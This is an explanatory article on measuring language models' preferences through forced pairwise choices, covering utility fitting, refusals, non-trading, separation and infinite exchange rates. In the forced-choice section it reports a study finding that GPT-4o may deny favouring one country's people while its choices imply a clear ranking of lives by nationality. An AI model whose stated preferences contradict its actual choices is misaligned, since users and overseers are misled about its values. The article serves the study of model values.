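# Refusals and infinite exchange rates in measuring the preferences of AI models

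## How preferences are estimated from choices, and which answers do not fit

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone values by having them choose. Economists and psychologists have used it on people for decades, and researchers now apply it to large language models. The researcher describes two outcomes, asks the model which it would pick, and repeats this many times over many pairs. A statistical model then converts the answers into utilities, numbers that place all the outcomes on one scale. Researchers can use this scale to calculate exchange rates, such as how large a payment a model would accept for an hour of its user's time.

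Estimating exchange rates from a model's choices assumes that the model will choose, and that enough of one good would persuade it to give up the other. These assumptions often fail. Some models decline to answer, and some keep one good however much of the other is on offer, so the exchange rate has no finite value. Researchers disagree about how to handle these cases.

### From answers to utilities

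A typical question describes two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asks the model to reply with one letter. A question that allows only those two answers is a forced choice. A single reply reveals little, because a language model samples its words from a probability distribution and may well answer A one time and B the next. It may also lean towards whichever option comes first. Researchers therefore repeat each question and swap the order. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to choose between every pair of items from sets of 50. They presented each pair in both orders and under four wordings, with randomly drawn letters as labels, and counted how often each item won.

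To get from counts to utilities they, like most of the field, start from a random utility model. Each option has a utility plus some random noise, and the chooser takes whichever total is higher at that moment. The formula for the choice probability depends on the shape of the noise. If the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the chance of choosing A is

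P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(A) − u(B)]))

This is the logit formula, called the Bradley–Terry model when the data are paired comparisons. The probability of choosing A depends only on the difference in utility between A and B. A difference of zero gives a 50% chance of A, a difference of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Equivalently, the utility difference equals the log-odds, the natural logarithm of P(A)/P(B). If a model picks A in 15 of 20 trials, the odds are three to one, so A's estimated utility is about 1.1 units higher than B's.

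The older alternative, from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, gives each option normally distributed noise with its own variance:

P(A) = Φ([μ(A) − μ(B)] / √[σ²(A) + σ²(B)])

Here μ is an option's average utility, σ² is the variance of its noise, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below z. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted this version to language models in *Utility Engineering*. When the variances are equal, the two curves are nearly the same after rescaling, so the choice between them rarely changes the point at which A and B are equally likely to be chosen.

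Fitting means searching for the utilities that make the observed answers most probable. If A beats B by 1 unit and B beats C by half a unit, then A beats C by 1.5 units, so it should be chosen over C about 82% of the time, even if nobody asked about A and C. A common check is to hold back some pairs and see how often the fitted utilities predict the choices between them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports an accuracy above 85% for all 28 of its Thurstone fits.

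That fit is good, but a minority of answers could still consistently depart from it. If the noise has the same distribution for every option, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. In nearly every combination of model and task, Chawla and colleagues found more violations of this rule than sampling noise could produce. In one dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues argue that a single model's answers mix several orderings, each internally consistent. A single utility scale is therefore an approximation, even when every answer is a clear A or B.

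### Exchange rates and the ladder of offers

An exchange rate is the amount of one good that the chooser is as likely to take as a given amount of another. In either formula, the two utilities are equal at that amount and P(A) is one half.

The direct way to find it is to hold one side of the choice fixed and raise the other in steps. Economists call such a ladder a multiple price list. In experiments on people they can build in good behaviour: in *I Choose For You* (2026), a click on one row of the list filled in all the others, so that every participant switched exactly once. A language model usually gets each rung as a separate question, and nothing stops it from switching back and forth. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, asked models to accept or decline payments on a user's behalf in return for some discomfort, at 100 offers from €0.10 to €1,000. They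 fitted a logit curve to the answers and took as the price the offer with a 50% chance of acceptance. For an hour's wait it ran from €0.20 with Gemini 2.0 Flash to about €11 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (One can also vary several features at once and divide the weight of a feature by the weight of money; *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates willingness to pay with a logit model for several options.)

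The curve can change abruptly. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, asking 50 times at each of the eleven amounts. Across their wider set of tasks, most frontier models went from always gambling to always taking the sure payment within a single step. When this happens, the exchange rate lies somewhere between two neighbouring offers, and only more closely spaced offers can narrow the range.

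In an invented example, researchers ask three models whether they would tell one lie in return for a donation to a hospital. They ask each model 20 times at each of six donation amounts.

| Donation | $10 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model: accepts | 0 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 17 | 20 |
| Second model: accepts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third model: refuses to answer | 4 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
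| Third model: accepts | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Third model: turns the offer down | 16 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first model behaves as the method expects. At the four middle offers its log-odds of accepting are −2.9, −1.4, 0.2 and 1.7, so each tenfold increase in the donation adds about 1.6 units. A straight line in the logarithm of the donation should therefore do:

log-odds of accepting = a + b × log₁₀(donation)

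The two choices are equally likely when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at a donation of 10^(−a/b). Fitting all six offers, including the ones at either end that got unanimous answers, gives a slightly steeper line, with a = −6.69 and b = 1.74. The exchange rate is then about 10^3.85, or roughly $7,000 per lie. This estimate is loose. With 120 answers, its approximate 95% interval runs from $3,300 to $15,000.

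### Five answers that do not fit

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines a "completeness index" as the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu. An index below one means that the model sometimes gives an answer other than A or B. Even an answer on the menu can fail to yield a usable exchange rate. Five cases are worth distinguishing because they have different causes.

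A refusal is a response that declines to choose, whether or not the question offered that answer. If the question explicitly offers a way to take neither option, that answer is an opt-out. Turning down the hospital donation is a choice to keep honesty, not a refusal. A refusal may not result from the model weighing the options, or even come from the model. Mikaelson and colleagues had to leave Claude Opus 5.5 out of their analysis because a safety filter blocked so many calls, with no reason given. On a question about how many decisions an AI system may take without human review, the refusal rate was 89% with the gamble printed first and 1% with the sure option first, a difference that is hard to attribute to a value.

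A model's measured refusal rate depends on how refusals are detected. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a program that searched for stock refusal phrases with judges who assessed the replies. The program overcounted refusals by GPT-5 mini, at 32.8% against the judges' 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway. It undercounted refusals by Claude Opus 5, at 7.0% against 11.5%.

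A neutral answer is one offered by the question that favours neither option, such as "equal" or "it depends". "Equal" places the utilities close together, which is the result a ladder is designed to find, while "it depends" suggests that the question left out something that matters. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) offered both answers to 24 models in abstract comparisons of values. The share of neutral replies ranged from 48.2% to 100%, and the researchers dropped these replies before ranking the values. By contrast, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models choosing between two patients in need of a kidney expressed indecision far less often than people did.

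Some outputs also do not fit because the researcher's software cannot read them as answers. Chawla and colleagues follow the common practice of discarding any output that matches neither label, but the software may be at fault. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), a parsing error left ratings stored for only 15.6% of 67,340 calls, and the researchers recovered the ratings from the saved replies. Treating the missing ratings as refusals would have been badly wrong, because the study had only 195 real refusals, all from GPT-5 (0.24% of its calls).

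A model may also give the same letter whichever order the options are in. Let p₁ be the probability that it chooses the lie when the lie comes first, and p₂ the probability when the lie comes second. The average of p₁ and p₂ estimates the preference, and the difference p₁ − p₂ measures the effect of position. A model that always answers A has p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, so its average is one half and its difference is 1. A model that picks either letter with equal probability has the same average but a difference of 0. Mazeika and colleagues interpret a constant letter as a sign of indifference, but the average alone cannot establish that.

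*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) used a fuller version of this comparison to separate a model's stance from the effects of position, of the words "yes" and "no", and of the label. Ten frontier models, run in a total of 23 configurations, answered moral dilemmas, and every configuration showed at least one of these effects, so the problem persists in newer models.

The last kind of answer that does not fit is non-trading, which means keeping the same good at every price offered. (Some transport studies use the word differently, for always picking the same labelled alternative, such as the car.) Mixtral 8x22B was a non-trader in the study by Cedro and colleagues because it would not accept a shock at half the user's pain tolerance for any sum up to €1,000. They reported its price as above €1,000 but entered it as exactly €1,000 when averaging across the four discomforts.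 The resulting average, €252.72, depends more on the highest sum offered than on Mixtral's preferences.

A model that won't trade at any price offered may hold a firm value, or it may be ignoring the price. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) put a fixed schedule of offers to twelve models in a bargaining game, and three of them never showed a threshold. One accepted every offer, taking 10 points when it could have had a guaranteed 40, in all 540 games. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked what payment would make up for an hour's delay in each of 193 countries, on a scale of payments that ended at $25. Mistral-Large-3 was at the $25 ceiling for every country under one wording, but two paraphrases gave continental averages between $9 and $18, so the ceiling result is weak evidence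 of a firm value.

### Two models without a rate

The second model in the invented example turned down all 120 offers, which makes it a non-trader. The logit fit that gave the first model a rate of $7,000 gives no finite rate here, a pattern known as separation. The second model's true rate might be $2 million, or there might be no sum for which it would lie.

The third model's results are harder to interpret. Without its 70 refusals, the share of offers it accepts rises from 0 of 16 at $10 to 3 of 6 at $10,000 and 1 of 1 at $1 million, roughly what one would expect from a model with a price near $10,000. But it never accepts more than three of the 20 trials at any offer, so with refusals included, no offer comes close to a 50% acceptance rate. Its refusals also become more frequent as the donation rises. The counts are compatible with two explanations: larger sums may tempt the model, which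 declines to say so, or they may make the question look more like a bribe.

There are four views on how to handle such data. The first is to force the choice by wording the question so that the model can answer only A or B, and to take the letter as evidence of a preference that the refusal had hidden. The second is to treat refusal as an answer in its own right, with a probability that the analysis must account for. The third is to record only a bound, which for the second model is "above $1 million". The fourth is to fit a different decision rule that does not assume enough money can always make up for a lie.

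## How an estimated exchange rate becomes infinite

An estimated exchange rate can be infinite, or implausibly large, for three reasons. The answers may be so one-sided that no finite utility fits them best. The chooser may respond so weakly to the amount offered that it would take an enormous amount to make up a small difference in utility. Or the chooser may require more than the largest amount offered. These problems need different remedies, but the number a statistics program prints rarely shows which one occurred.

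### Unanimous answers

The second model in the invented example turned down all 120 offers. Suppose that its curve has the same slope as the first model's, 1.74 units of log-odds per tenfold increase in the donation. Maximum likelihood, the fitting method described earlier, then has only the even point to find, the donation at which acceptance reaches 50%. The likelihood, here the probability of 120 rejections, depends on it as follows:

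| Even point | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 120 rejections | 0.00000002 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The probability keeps climbing towards 1 without reaching it, so the best-fitting even point is infinite, a problem known as separation. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) distinguishes complete separation, where some combination of the predictors divides the answers perfectly, from quasi-complete separation, where some observations lie exactly on the dividing line.

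If the slope can also vary, the answers constrain the price even less. A nearly vertical curve that crosses 50% at $1.1 million fits the 120 rejections as well as a gentle one that crosses at $1 trillion, so the rejections rule out a low price but don't show how high it is.

Separation doesn't always make the exchange rate infinite, either. A model that rejects every offer up to $1,000 and accepts every offer from $10,000 has an infinite slope, but its price lies between those two offers. The result is worse if the researchers stop questioning the first model after $100, when it has accepted 0 of 20 offers and then 1 of 20. The best-fitting slope is again infinite, and as the slope grows, the even point approaches $100, an offer the model rejected 19 times out of 20.

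L. R. Ford proved in 1957 that the Bradley–Terry model, which fits utilities to paired comparisons, has finite, unique best-fitting utilities if and only if, however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states the same condition another way: if an arrow runs from each winner to the item it beat, it must be possible to travel from any item to any other along the arrows. No arrow leads to an item that always wins, so the condition fails and the item's best-fitting utility is infinite.

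Whole groups of outcomes can also fail the test. If every outcome that saves a life beats every outcome that pays money, the rate between lives and money has no finite estimate, though the rates among the lives may still be finite. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) treats Ford's condition as a case of separation in logistic regression and gives a graph procedure for analysing the data when some estimates do not exist.

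*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that researchers can check the condition only after collecting the answers. The condition is more likely to hold when there are many comparisons and the items are similar in strength. Mazeika and colleagues' sampling scheme probably helps, because it favours pairs whose current utility estimates are close, where upsets are most common. But they put most prompts to a model only ten times, and an option with a 95% chance of winning each comparison will win all ten 60% of the time.

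### A slope near zero

A rate can also explode when the answers are thoroughly mixed. To compare quantities of different goods, Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve to each good's utilities:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of units, a is the slope and b is the utility of a single unit. (The letters are the other way round from the donation line, where b was the slope.) To find how many units match some other outcome with utility U, set the two utilities equal and solve for N:

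a ln N + b = U, so ln N = (U − b)/a, so N = exp((U − b)/a)

The slope sits in the denominator of an exponent, and small slopes have violent effects:

| Slope a | Units needed to close a utility gap of 1 | Units needed to close a gap of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | 8 × 10²³ |

If the estimated slope falls just below zero, to −0.02, the estimated exchange rate for a gap of 1 drops to 2 × 10⁻²² units. A slope whose margin of error includes zero is therefore compatible with nearly any exchange rate.

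Mazeika and colleagues drop a good when the mean squared error of its fitted curve exceeds 0.05. This removes goods whose utilities stray from the curve, but not goods whose utility barely changes with quantity, because a nearly flat curve fits their data well.

The same arithmetic helps explain why exchange rates are less stable than rankings. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose among 50 outcomes, either as a bare question or while writing something, such as a news article or a Reddit post. The broad ordering across categories stayed the same when the task changed, but exchange rates moved by a median factor of 2.47. With a slope of 0.1, a shift of only 0.09 in the utility gap would change an exchange rate by that much.

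The third invented model shows the problem on a ladder. If its refusals count as failures to accept, the data are not separated, and a logit fit converges. It gives a slope of 0.15 per tenfold increase, with a standard error of 0.20, and an even point of about $3 × 10¹⁹. This even point is not a usable estimate of the price of a lie, because calculating it involves dividing by a slope that these data can't distinguish from zero.

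### A ladder that stops too low

Suppose the researchers had stopped at $1,000 with the first model, after 0, 1 and 4 acceptances out of 20. The fitted even point would be about $5,200, fairly close to the $7,000 from the full ladder. But this estimate would be higher than any offer made, so it would depend entirely on the assumption that the curve continues in the same way above $1,000.

How much trust it deserves depends on how one computes the interval. The common shortcut, the delta method, treats the error in a ratio as symmetric and roughly normal. Here it gives $390 to $70,000. Carson and Czajkowski (2019), in *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay*, object that this method returns a finite interval whatever the data, whereas a valid method must be able to return an infinite one when the denominator might be zero. Fieller's method can. It keeps every even point that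 the data do not reject, and for the shortened ladder it keeps everything from about $1,250 up, with no upper end. (It also keeps some absurdly tiny sums, which correspond to a curve sloping the wrong way.)

On the full ladder the two methods nearly agree. Fieller's interval runs from $3,100 to $16,000, and the delta method's runs from $3,300 to $15,000. Carson and Czajkowski cite an old rule that the delta method is adequate only if the denominator, here the slope, is more than 8.75 standard errors from zero. The first model's slope is 5.7 standard errors from zero on the full ladder, so the rule looks strict for this case. On the shortened ladder the slope is only 1.9 standard errors from zero, and the delta method is badly misleading.

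If the ladder stops even lower, there are no acceptances and the data become separated. A short ladder can therefore cause separation, but the answers alone can't show whether it did. The same uncertainty applies to any real model that rejects the highest sum offered, and some researchers would record only a bound on the exchange rate in such cases.

### Why software still prints a number

Fitting programs approach the maximum likelihood in steps and stop when a step improves the fit by less than a small tolerance. Under separation, there is no maximum. *Robust model-based estimation for binary outcomes in genomics studies* (2021) describes how the estimates then head for infinity while the log-likelihood flattens out. On the second model's answers, each step of the standard algorithm lowers the log-odds of accepting by about 1 and cuts the remaining possible improvement in fit by a factor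 of about 2.7. The program soon stops and prints its current estimates. The fitted slope is zero throughout, so a script that computes the even point from it divides by zero or by rounding error.

In *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, Kosmidis and Firth (2018) fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 262 games from the start of an NBA season, including 17 played by the Philadelphia 76ers, who lost them all. The standard R routine estimated the 76ers' strength at −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 845, and gave no warning. Both numbers are finite stand-ins for infinite values. Taken literally, they imply no significant difference between the 76ers and the Spurs, who had won 13 of 17.

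The problem doesn't always show up as a huge coefficient with a huge standard error. Rusch and colleagues analysed a survey about trips to a Texas lake, in which everybody who had paid the annual fee had also visited. A logit model gave the fee a coefficient of 15.98 with a standard error of 603. When they changed the link function, the formula that turns the predictors into probabilities, the coefficient became 0.72 with a standard error of 0.08, which looks normal. Convergence warnings during fitting were the only sign of the problem.

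Other packages respond to separation in ways that could do harm here. By default, Stata removes the predictor responsible, along with the observations it predicts perfectly, and fits the model to the remaining data. In a study of exchange rates, this may mean removing the price.

### Penalties and priors

The most widely used repair is Firth's penalised likelihood. Instead of the log-likelihood ℓ(β), one maximises

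ℓ(β) + ½ log |I(β)|

where β stands for the coefficients and |I(β)| is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how much the data can reveal about them. As any coefficient runs off to infinity the information falls to zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and the penalty halts the climb. Kosmidis and Firth proved that the resulting estimates are always finite, provided that no predictor is redundant, and that the penalty pulls the fitted probabilities towards one half. In Bayesian terms, it amounts to putting a particular prior, Jeffreys' prior, on the coefficients. Similar penalties work for the normal curve that Thurstone's model uses.

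In the simplest case, where only two options are compared, the penalty is equivalent to adding half a win and half a loss. An option that wins 20 out of 20 comparisons then gets a utility lead of ln(20.5/0.5), or 3.7. If it wins 200 out of 200, the lead is 6.0. So when an option always wins, the size of its estimated lead depends on how many times the researchers asked.

Firth's method can give finite coefficients without giving a finite ratio between them. For the second invented model, it gives a finite intercept and a slope of exactly zero. The estimated chance of accepting is therefore 1 in 122 at every donation, and there is still no even point.

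A Bayesian analysis can force a finite estimate by putting a prior on the even point. For example, the slope can be kept at 1.74 and the prior can be a bell curve over the logarithm of the donation, centred on $10,000. If the prior's standard deviation is two powers of ten, which puts 95% of the prior between about $1 and $80 million, the median estimate after the 120 rejections is a little over $200 million. The estimate rises to about $5 billion with a standard deviation of four powers of ten, and to over $1 trillion with eight. The first model's rate would stay at about $7,000 under any of these priors, because its answers, rather than the prior, determine the result.

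The same thing happens in physics. *Biases in Inverse Ising Estimates of Near-Critical Behaviour* (2023) estimated how strongly the elements of a physical system influence one another. Under separation, the largest estimates were around 400 without a penalty and around 4 with Firth's penalty. Rusch and colleagues list several other remedies, including ridge penalties and Cauchy priors, and report the view that these remedies do not really solve the inference problem. That view seems right for exchange rates. Penalties help keep the rest of a large model stable when one item always wins, but the rate for that item comes mostly from the penalty. Anyone who reports that rate should show how it changes with the prior.

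### Ratios with no mean

Economists met a related problem when averaging willingness to pay over many people. Each person's willingness to pay is a ratio with the price coefficient as its denominator. If that coefficient varies from person to person, it may be close to zero for some people, which makes their ratios enormous.

Daly, Hess and Train (2012), in *Assuring finite moments for willingness to pay in random coefficients models*, worked out when the average ratio exists. If the two coefficients vary independently, the mean ratio is finite only if the mean of 1/β is finite. That mean is the integral of f(β)/β, where f(β) is the density of the price coefficient's size. When f is above zero at β = 0, the integrand behaves like 1/β near zero and the integral diverges. The mean ratio is therefore not finite for normal distributions, including those cut off at zero, or for uniform distributions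 that start at zero. A triangular distribution whose density falls to zero at β = 0 gives a finite mean but an infinite variance. The lognormal density falls fast enough near zero for both to be finite.

Simulation can make an infinite mean look finite. Daly and colleagues simulated the value of travel time with a uniformly distributed price coefficient, drawing ten million values in each of ten runs. The simulated means averaged about £60 an hour, with a standard deviation of £14 across runs, though the true mean is infinite. The median was £6 in every run. Trimming the extreme draws makes the mean more stable but doesn't solve the problem. With a normally distributed price coefficient, trimming 1% gave a variance of 1,955 and trimming 10% gave 171, so the variance in effect depends on how much the analyst chooses to trim.

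Sampling error causes the same problem even with a single chooser. Carson and Czajkowski simulated a ratio of two estimates that were each just significant at the 5% level. Its standard deviation was 0.82 with 100 draws and 12,770 with 100 million, while the median settled at 0.97. Researchers who average a language model's exchange rates over wordings or simulated draws run the same risk, and the median is the safer summary.

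One way to avoid this problem is to estimate willingness to pay directly, in money units. The usual model gives each person a price coefficient λ and a feature coefficient c, then derives the willingness to pay w = c/λ. The alternative writes c as λw and puts a distribution on w itself. If the analyst assumes that w is normal, its mean must be finite. Train and Weeks (2005), in *Discrete Choice Models in Preference Space and Willingness-to-Pay Space*, found that the alternative gave more reasonable distributions of willingness to pay but fitted their data less well. Scarpa, Thiene and Train (2006), in *Utility in WTP space*, used records of day trips by 858 members of the Italian Alpine Club and found that the alternative both gave more reasonable distributions and fitted the data better.

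Money units help with averages and with the long tails that near-zero price coefficients create, but they do not help with separation. The two forms describe the same choice probabilities, so the likelihood for the second invented model still keeps rising as w increases.

### Telling the causes apart

The first step is to check the raw counts. A proper test for separation is better than looking for odd coefficients. Rusch and colleagues describe software that runs such a test by linear programming, and for paired comparisons one can follow the arrows of Ford's graph. If the data are not separated, the next step is to check the slope, its standard error, and whether Fieller's interval is bounded. After these checks, only asking new questions will help.

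| Cause | Answers so far | More trials at the same offers | Higher offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation by chance | Unanimous, or split cleanly by price, from few trials | Contrary answers appear | Not needed if the offers already span the price |
| Slope near zero | Mixed, at much the same rate at every offer | The slope becomes more precise and stays small | Acceptance hardly changes |
| Ladder too low | Acceptance absent, or rising but below half at the top | Little change | Acceptance passes one half |
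| Non-trading | Unanimous | Still unanimous | Still unanimous |

Running more trials makes complete separation less likely to arise by chance. In simulations for *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024), it did so in 18% of data sets with 49 observations, 3.4% of those with 98, and none of those with 490. But a large sample doesn't rule out infinite estimates. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) found them in a data set of about 5.5 million observations.

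When a model's weights are public, researchers can read its utilities from its internal scores instead of counting sampled answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* shows that this works when the model must answer with a single token, because the rule by which it picks the token is then exactly a logit model. The scores can differ between offers even when every sampled answer is the same. If the second model's log-odds of accepting rose from −14 at $10 to −9 at $1 million, it would be responding to money, and a straight line against the logarithm of the amount would put its even point at a quadrillion dollars. If the log-odds stayed at −14, the slope would be zero. However, the quadrillion-dollar estimate extrapolates over nine powers of ten, and such tiny probabilities may reflect stray features of the wording more than the price.

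Measuring the second model from sampled answers alone requires both more trials and higher offers. Twenty rejections at $1 million are compatible with an acceptance rate of up to 14%, and 300 would lower that limit to about 1%. Offers of $10 million and $1 billion would test whether the ladder was too short. If the model rejects those as well, it might have a still higher price, or it might follow a lexicographic rule that puts honesty before any sum. A longer ladder can only raise the lowest price that remains possible.

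## The case for forcing every choice

The third model in the invented example declined to answer 70 of its 120 questions. On the first of the four views, the researchers should have permitted only A or B as an answer. The model would then have had to show which way it leans, and the analysis would not have had to treat refusals separately.

The view rests on a property of random utility models. If a chooser with no preference is forced to pick and does so arbitrarily, its picks will split about evenly over many trials. The fitted model turns an even split into equal utilities, which correctly describes indifference. So forcing a choice does no harm when an AI model is indifferent, and it can reveal a preference that the AI model has but won't state. Mazeika and colleagues think they have found such a preference in GPT-4o. They report that it may deny favouring one country's people when a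 user asks outright, although its choices between saving different numbers of lives in different countries imply a clear ranking.

A forced answer might also help predict what an AI agent would do when it can't abstain. An agent with one ambulance to send and two callers is in that position, because sending the ambulance nowhere is also a decision. A refusal in a survey gives little idea of what the agent would do then.

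### How the design works

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They gave 23 models, 18 open-source and five proprietary, pairs of these outcomes to compare. They presented the two outcomes as observations about the state of the world, asked which implied state the model would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". For each pair, they sampled ten answers in each order and calculated the share of the 20 that chose each outcome.

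Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. The researchers query 8,965 of them, about 7%, and choose most of these using the answers to earlier ones. In the first round, they pair outcomes at random so that each appears in two pairs. They then fit provisional utilities and pick the next 500 pairs, favouring those in the lowest 10% by utility gap and the lowest 20% by number of comparisons so far. They refit and choose again after each round. The final Thurstone fit estimates 1,000 numbers, two for each outcome.

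The main evidence that these utilities are meaningful comes from random pairs held back from the fit. GPT-4o's utilities predicted its choices on those pairs with 92.0% accuracy. The same procedure reached only 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answered A or B at random. If forced answers were mostly arbitrary, GPT-4o's result should have been much closer to the random chooser's.

Two other findings support the view. Linear formulas applied to the models' internal activations predicted the utilities, and in larger models these predictions accounted for the choices nearly as well as the directly fitted utilities did. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also stayed highly correlated when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, changed the labels, rephrased the question or added typing errors. A model that merely obeyed an instruction to print a letter would probably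 not produce these results.

Exchange rates calculated from the logarithmic curves described earlier imply that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

### What a constant letter shows

When forced to choose, even frontier models sometimes give the same letter, A or B, whichever outcome comes first. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model with no preference between the outcomes picks one letter as a default. Averaging over the two orders then gives each outcome a 50% share, as random choice would.

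Their clearest example is GPT-4o's choice between a car and a sum of money. When the sum was $3,000, GPT-4o answered A whichever option was listed first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car in both. It therefore gave the same letter at a sum between one where it clearly preferred the car and one where it clearly preferred the money, which is where one would expect indifference.

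They also found that, across a wide range of models, utilities fitted with averaging predicted held-out choices markedly better than utilities fitted without it. Without averaging, if a model always answers A for a pair, whichever outcome came first looks like the decisive winner, and no set of utilities can predict that.

The better fit is weaker evidence for indifference than it looks, because averaging would improve predictions whatever caused the constant letter. Suppose that the car's utility lead over the money is Δ, and that the letter A has a pull of c regardless of what it stands for. The log-odds of choosing the car are then Δ + c when the car is A, and Δ − c when it is B. With a pull of 3, the results are as follows:

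| Utility lead of the car | Chosen when it is A | Chosen when it is B | Average | With no pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 73% |
| 2 | 99% | 27% | 63% | 88% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 73% | 87% | 98% |

The average is always above 50% for the preferred option and exactly 50% at a true tie, however strong the pull of the letter. The letter bias therefore doesn't distort an exchange rate based on the even point, which is a strength of the design. But it does make weak preferences look weaker. A utility lead of 1 is measured as about 0.2, or a 55% average, and 20 answers are far too few to distinguish that from 50%. So a model that always gives the same letter may still have a preference, but one that is weak compared with the pull of the letter.

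It also doesn't show that the model finds the two options equally good. A person may be unable to rank two careers and still not think them equal. Philosophers test for this by improving one option slightly. If the model values $3,000 and the car exactly equally, it should slightly prefer $3,100 to the car. If it has no ranking, the extra $100 may make no difference. GPT-4o's answers at $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000 fit both explanations because the amounts are so far apart.

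Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have "preferential gaps", pairs of outcomes on which it does not decide. Their design can't record these gaps, because every answer counts towards one outcome or the other. They treat growing decisiveness in larger models as a sign that the models' preferences are becoming complete, meaning that a model can rank any two outcomes or call them equal. But by that definition, a model that was indifferent between all outcomes would also have complete preferences. Decisiveness is worth measuring, but it can't show whether indecisive answers were ties or gaps.

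### What happens to protected values

Forcing a choice doesn't help with the second invented model, which answered every question and turned down all 120 offers. Its honesty looks like a protected value, one it won't trade for any amount of anything else. The forced-choice design can hide such a value in several ways.

The first is the choice of pairs. If honesty wins its early comparisons, its estimated utility rises, and the sampling scheme mostly compares it with other highly ranked outcomes. This is efficient for building a ranking, since it avoids asking 50 more questions to confirm that the model prefers honesty to a kayak. But finding out whether the model would lie for any payment requires comparing honesty with larger and larger payments, even when honesty is heavily favored.

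Fitting a utility model fills the gap with an inference from other comparisons. Suppose $1 million beats some third outcome, such as a new museum, in 20% of trials, and the museum beats honesty in 20%. A logit model then predicts that $1 million would beat honesty about 6% of the time, and a Thurstone model makes a similar prediction. But the AI model might never take the money. A utility scale cannot represent this exception, because it assumes that two outcomes which both trade against a third also trade against each other.

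Accuracy on held-out pairs is unlikely to expose the mistake. Any one outcome appears in only 0.4% of all pairs, so the utilities could be wrong about every comparison involving honesty and GPT-4o's 92.0% accuracy would barely change. A researcher interested in protected values would need to report accuracy separately for the outcomes they suspect are protected.

The exclusion rules can remove further evidence. Mazeika and colleagues drop goods whose logarithmic curves fit badly. If a model cared only about reaching some threshold, a good might have a utility of 0 for 1, 10 or 100 units and 1 for 1,000 or 10,000 units. The best logarithmic curve for that good has an error of 0.06, just above their limit of 0.05, so the good would be left out of the exchange-rate plots.

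The researchers applied a similar rule in their study of patience. Each model chose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 one to 60 months later. The researchers estimated the delayed sum worth as much as $1,000 now, and excluded models whose answers did not produce consistent curves. A model that always took the money now would have no such sum within the range, so the rule could exclude it for being a non-trader.

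These exclusions are reasonable, because a badly fitting curve gives a misleading exchange rate, and omitting the good is better than reporting that rate. But the goods and models that remain were selected partly because they trade smoothly, so their close fit can't be evidence that models in general trade smoothly.

Mazeika and colleagues concede part of this in their list of limitations. They note that deontological constraints, which forbid an action whatever its consequences, fit into a utility function only if some outcomes have infinite values, and conclude that utilities are necessary but not sufficient for a complete account of value. This matters because models' refusals to lie, or to help with serious harm, are among the values that safety researchers most want to measure.

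### Replies that are neither A nor B

A model told to answer only A or B may not obey. Mazeika and colleagues describe "normalizing" the 20 replies into a distribution over the two outcomes, but they do not explain what they did with replies that contained neither letter. Discarding those replies or dividing them equally between the outcomes would each be consistent with normalizing.

The choice can matter a great deal. These are the prices of a lie that a logit fit gives for the third invented model, depending on how the researchers count its 70 refusals:

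| How each refusal counts | Estimated price of a lie |
|---|---|
| Not at all | $9,000 |
| As half an acceptance and half a rejection | $74,000 |
| As a rejection | $3 × 10¹⁹ |

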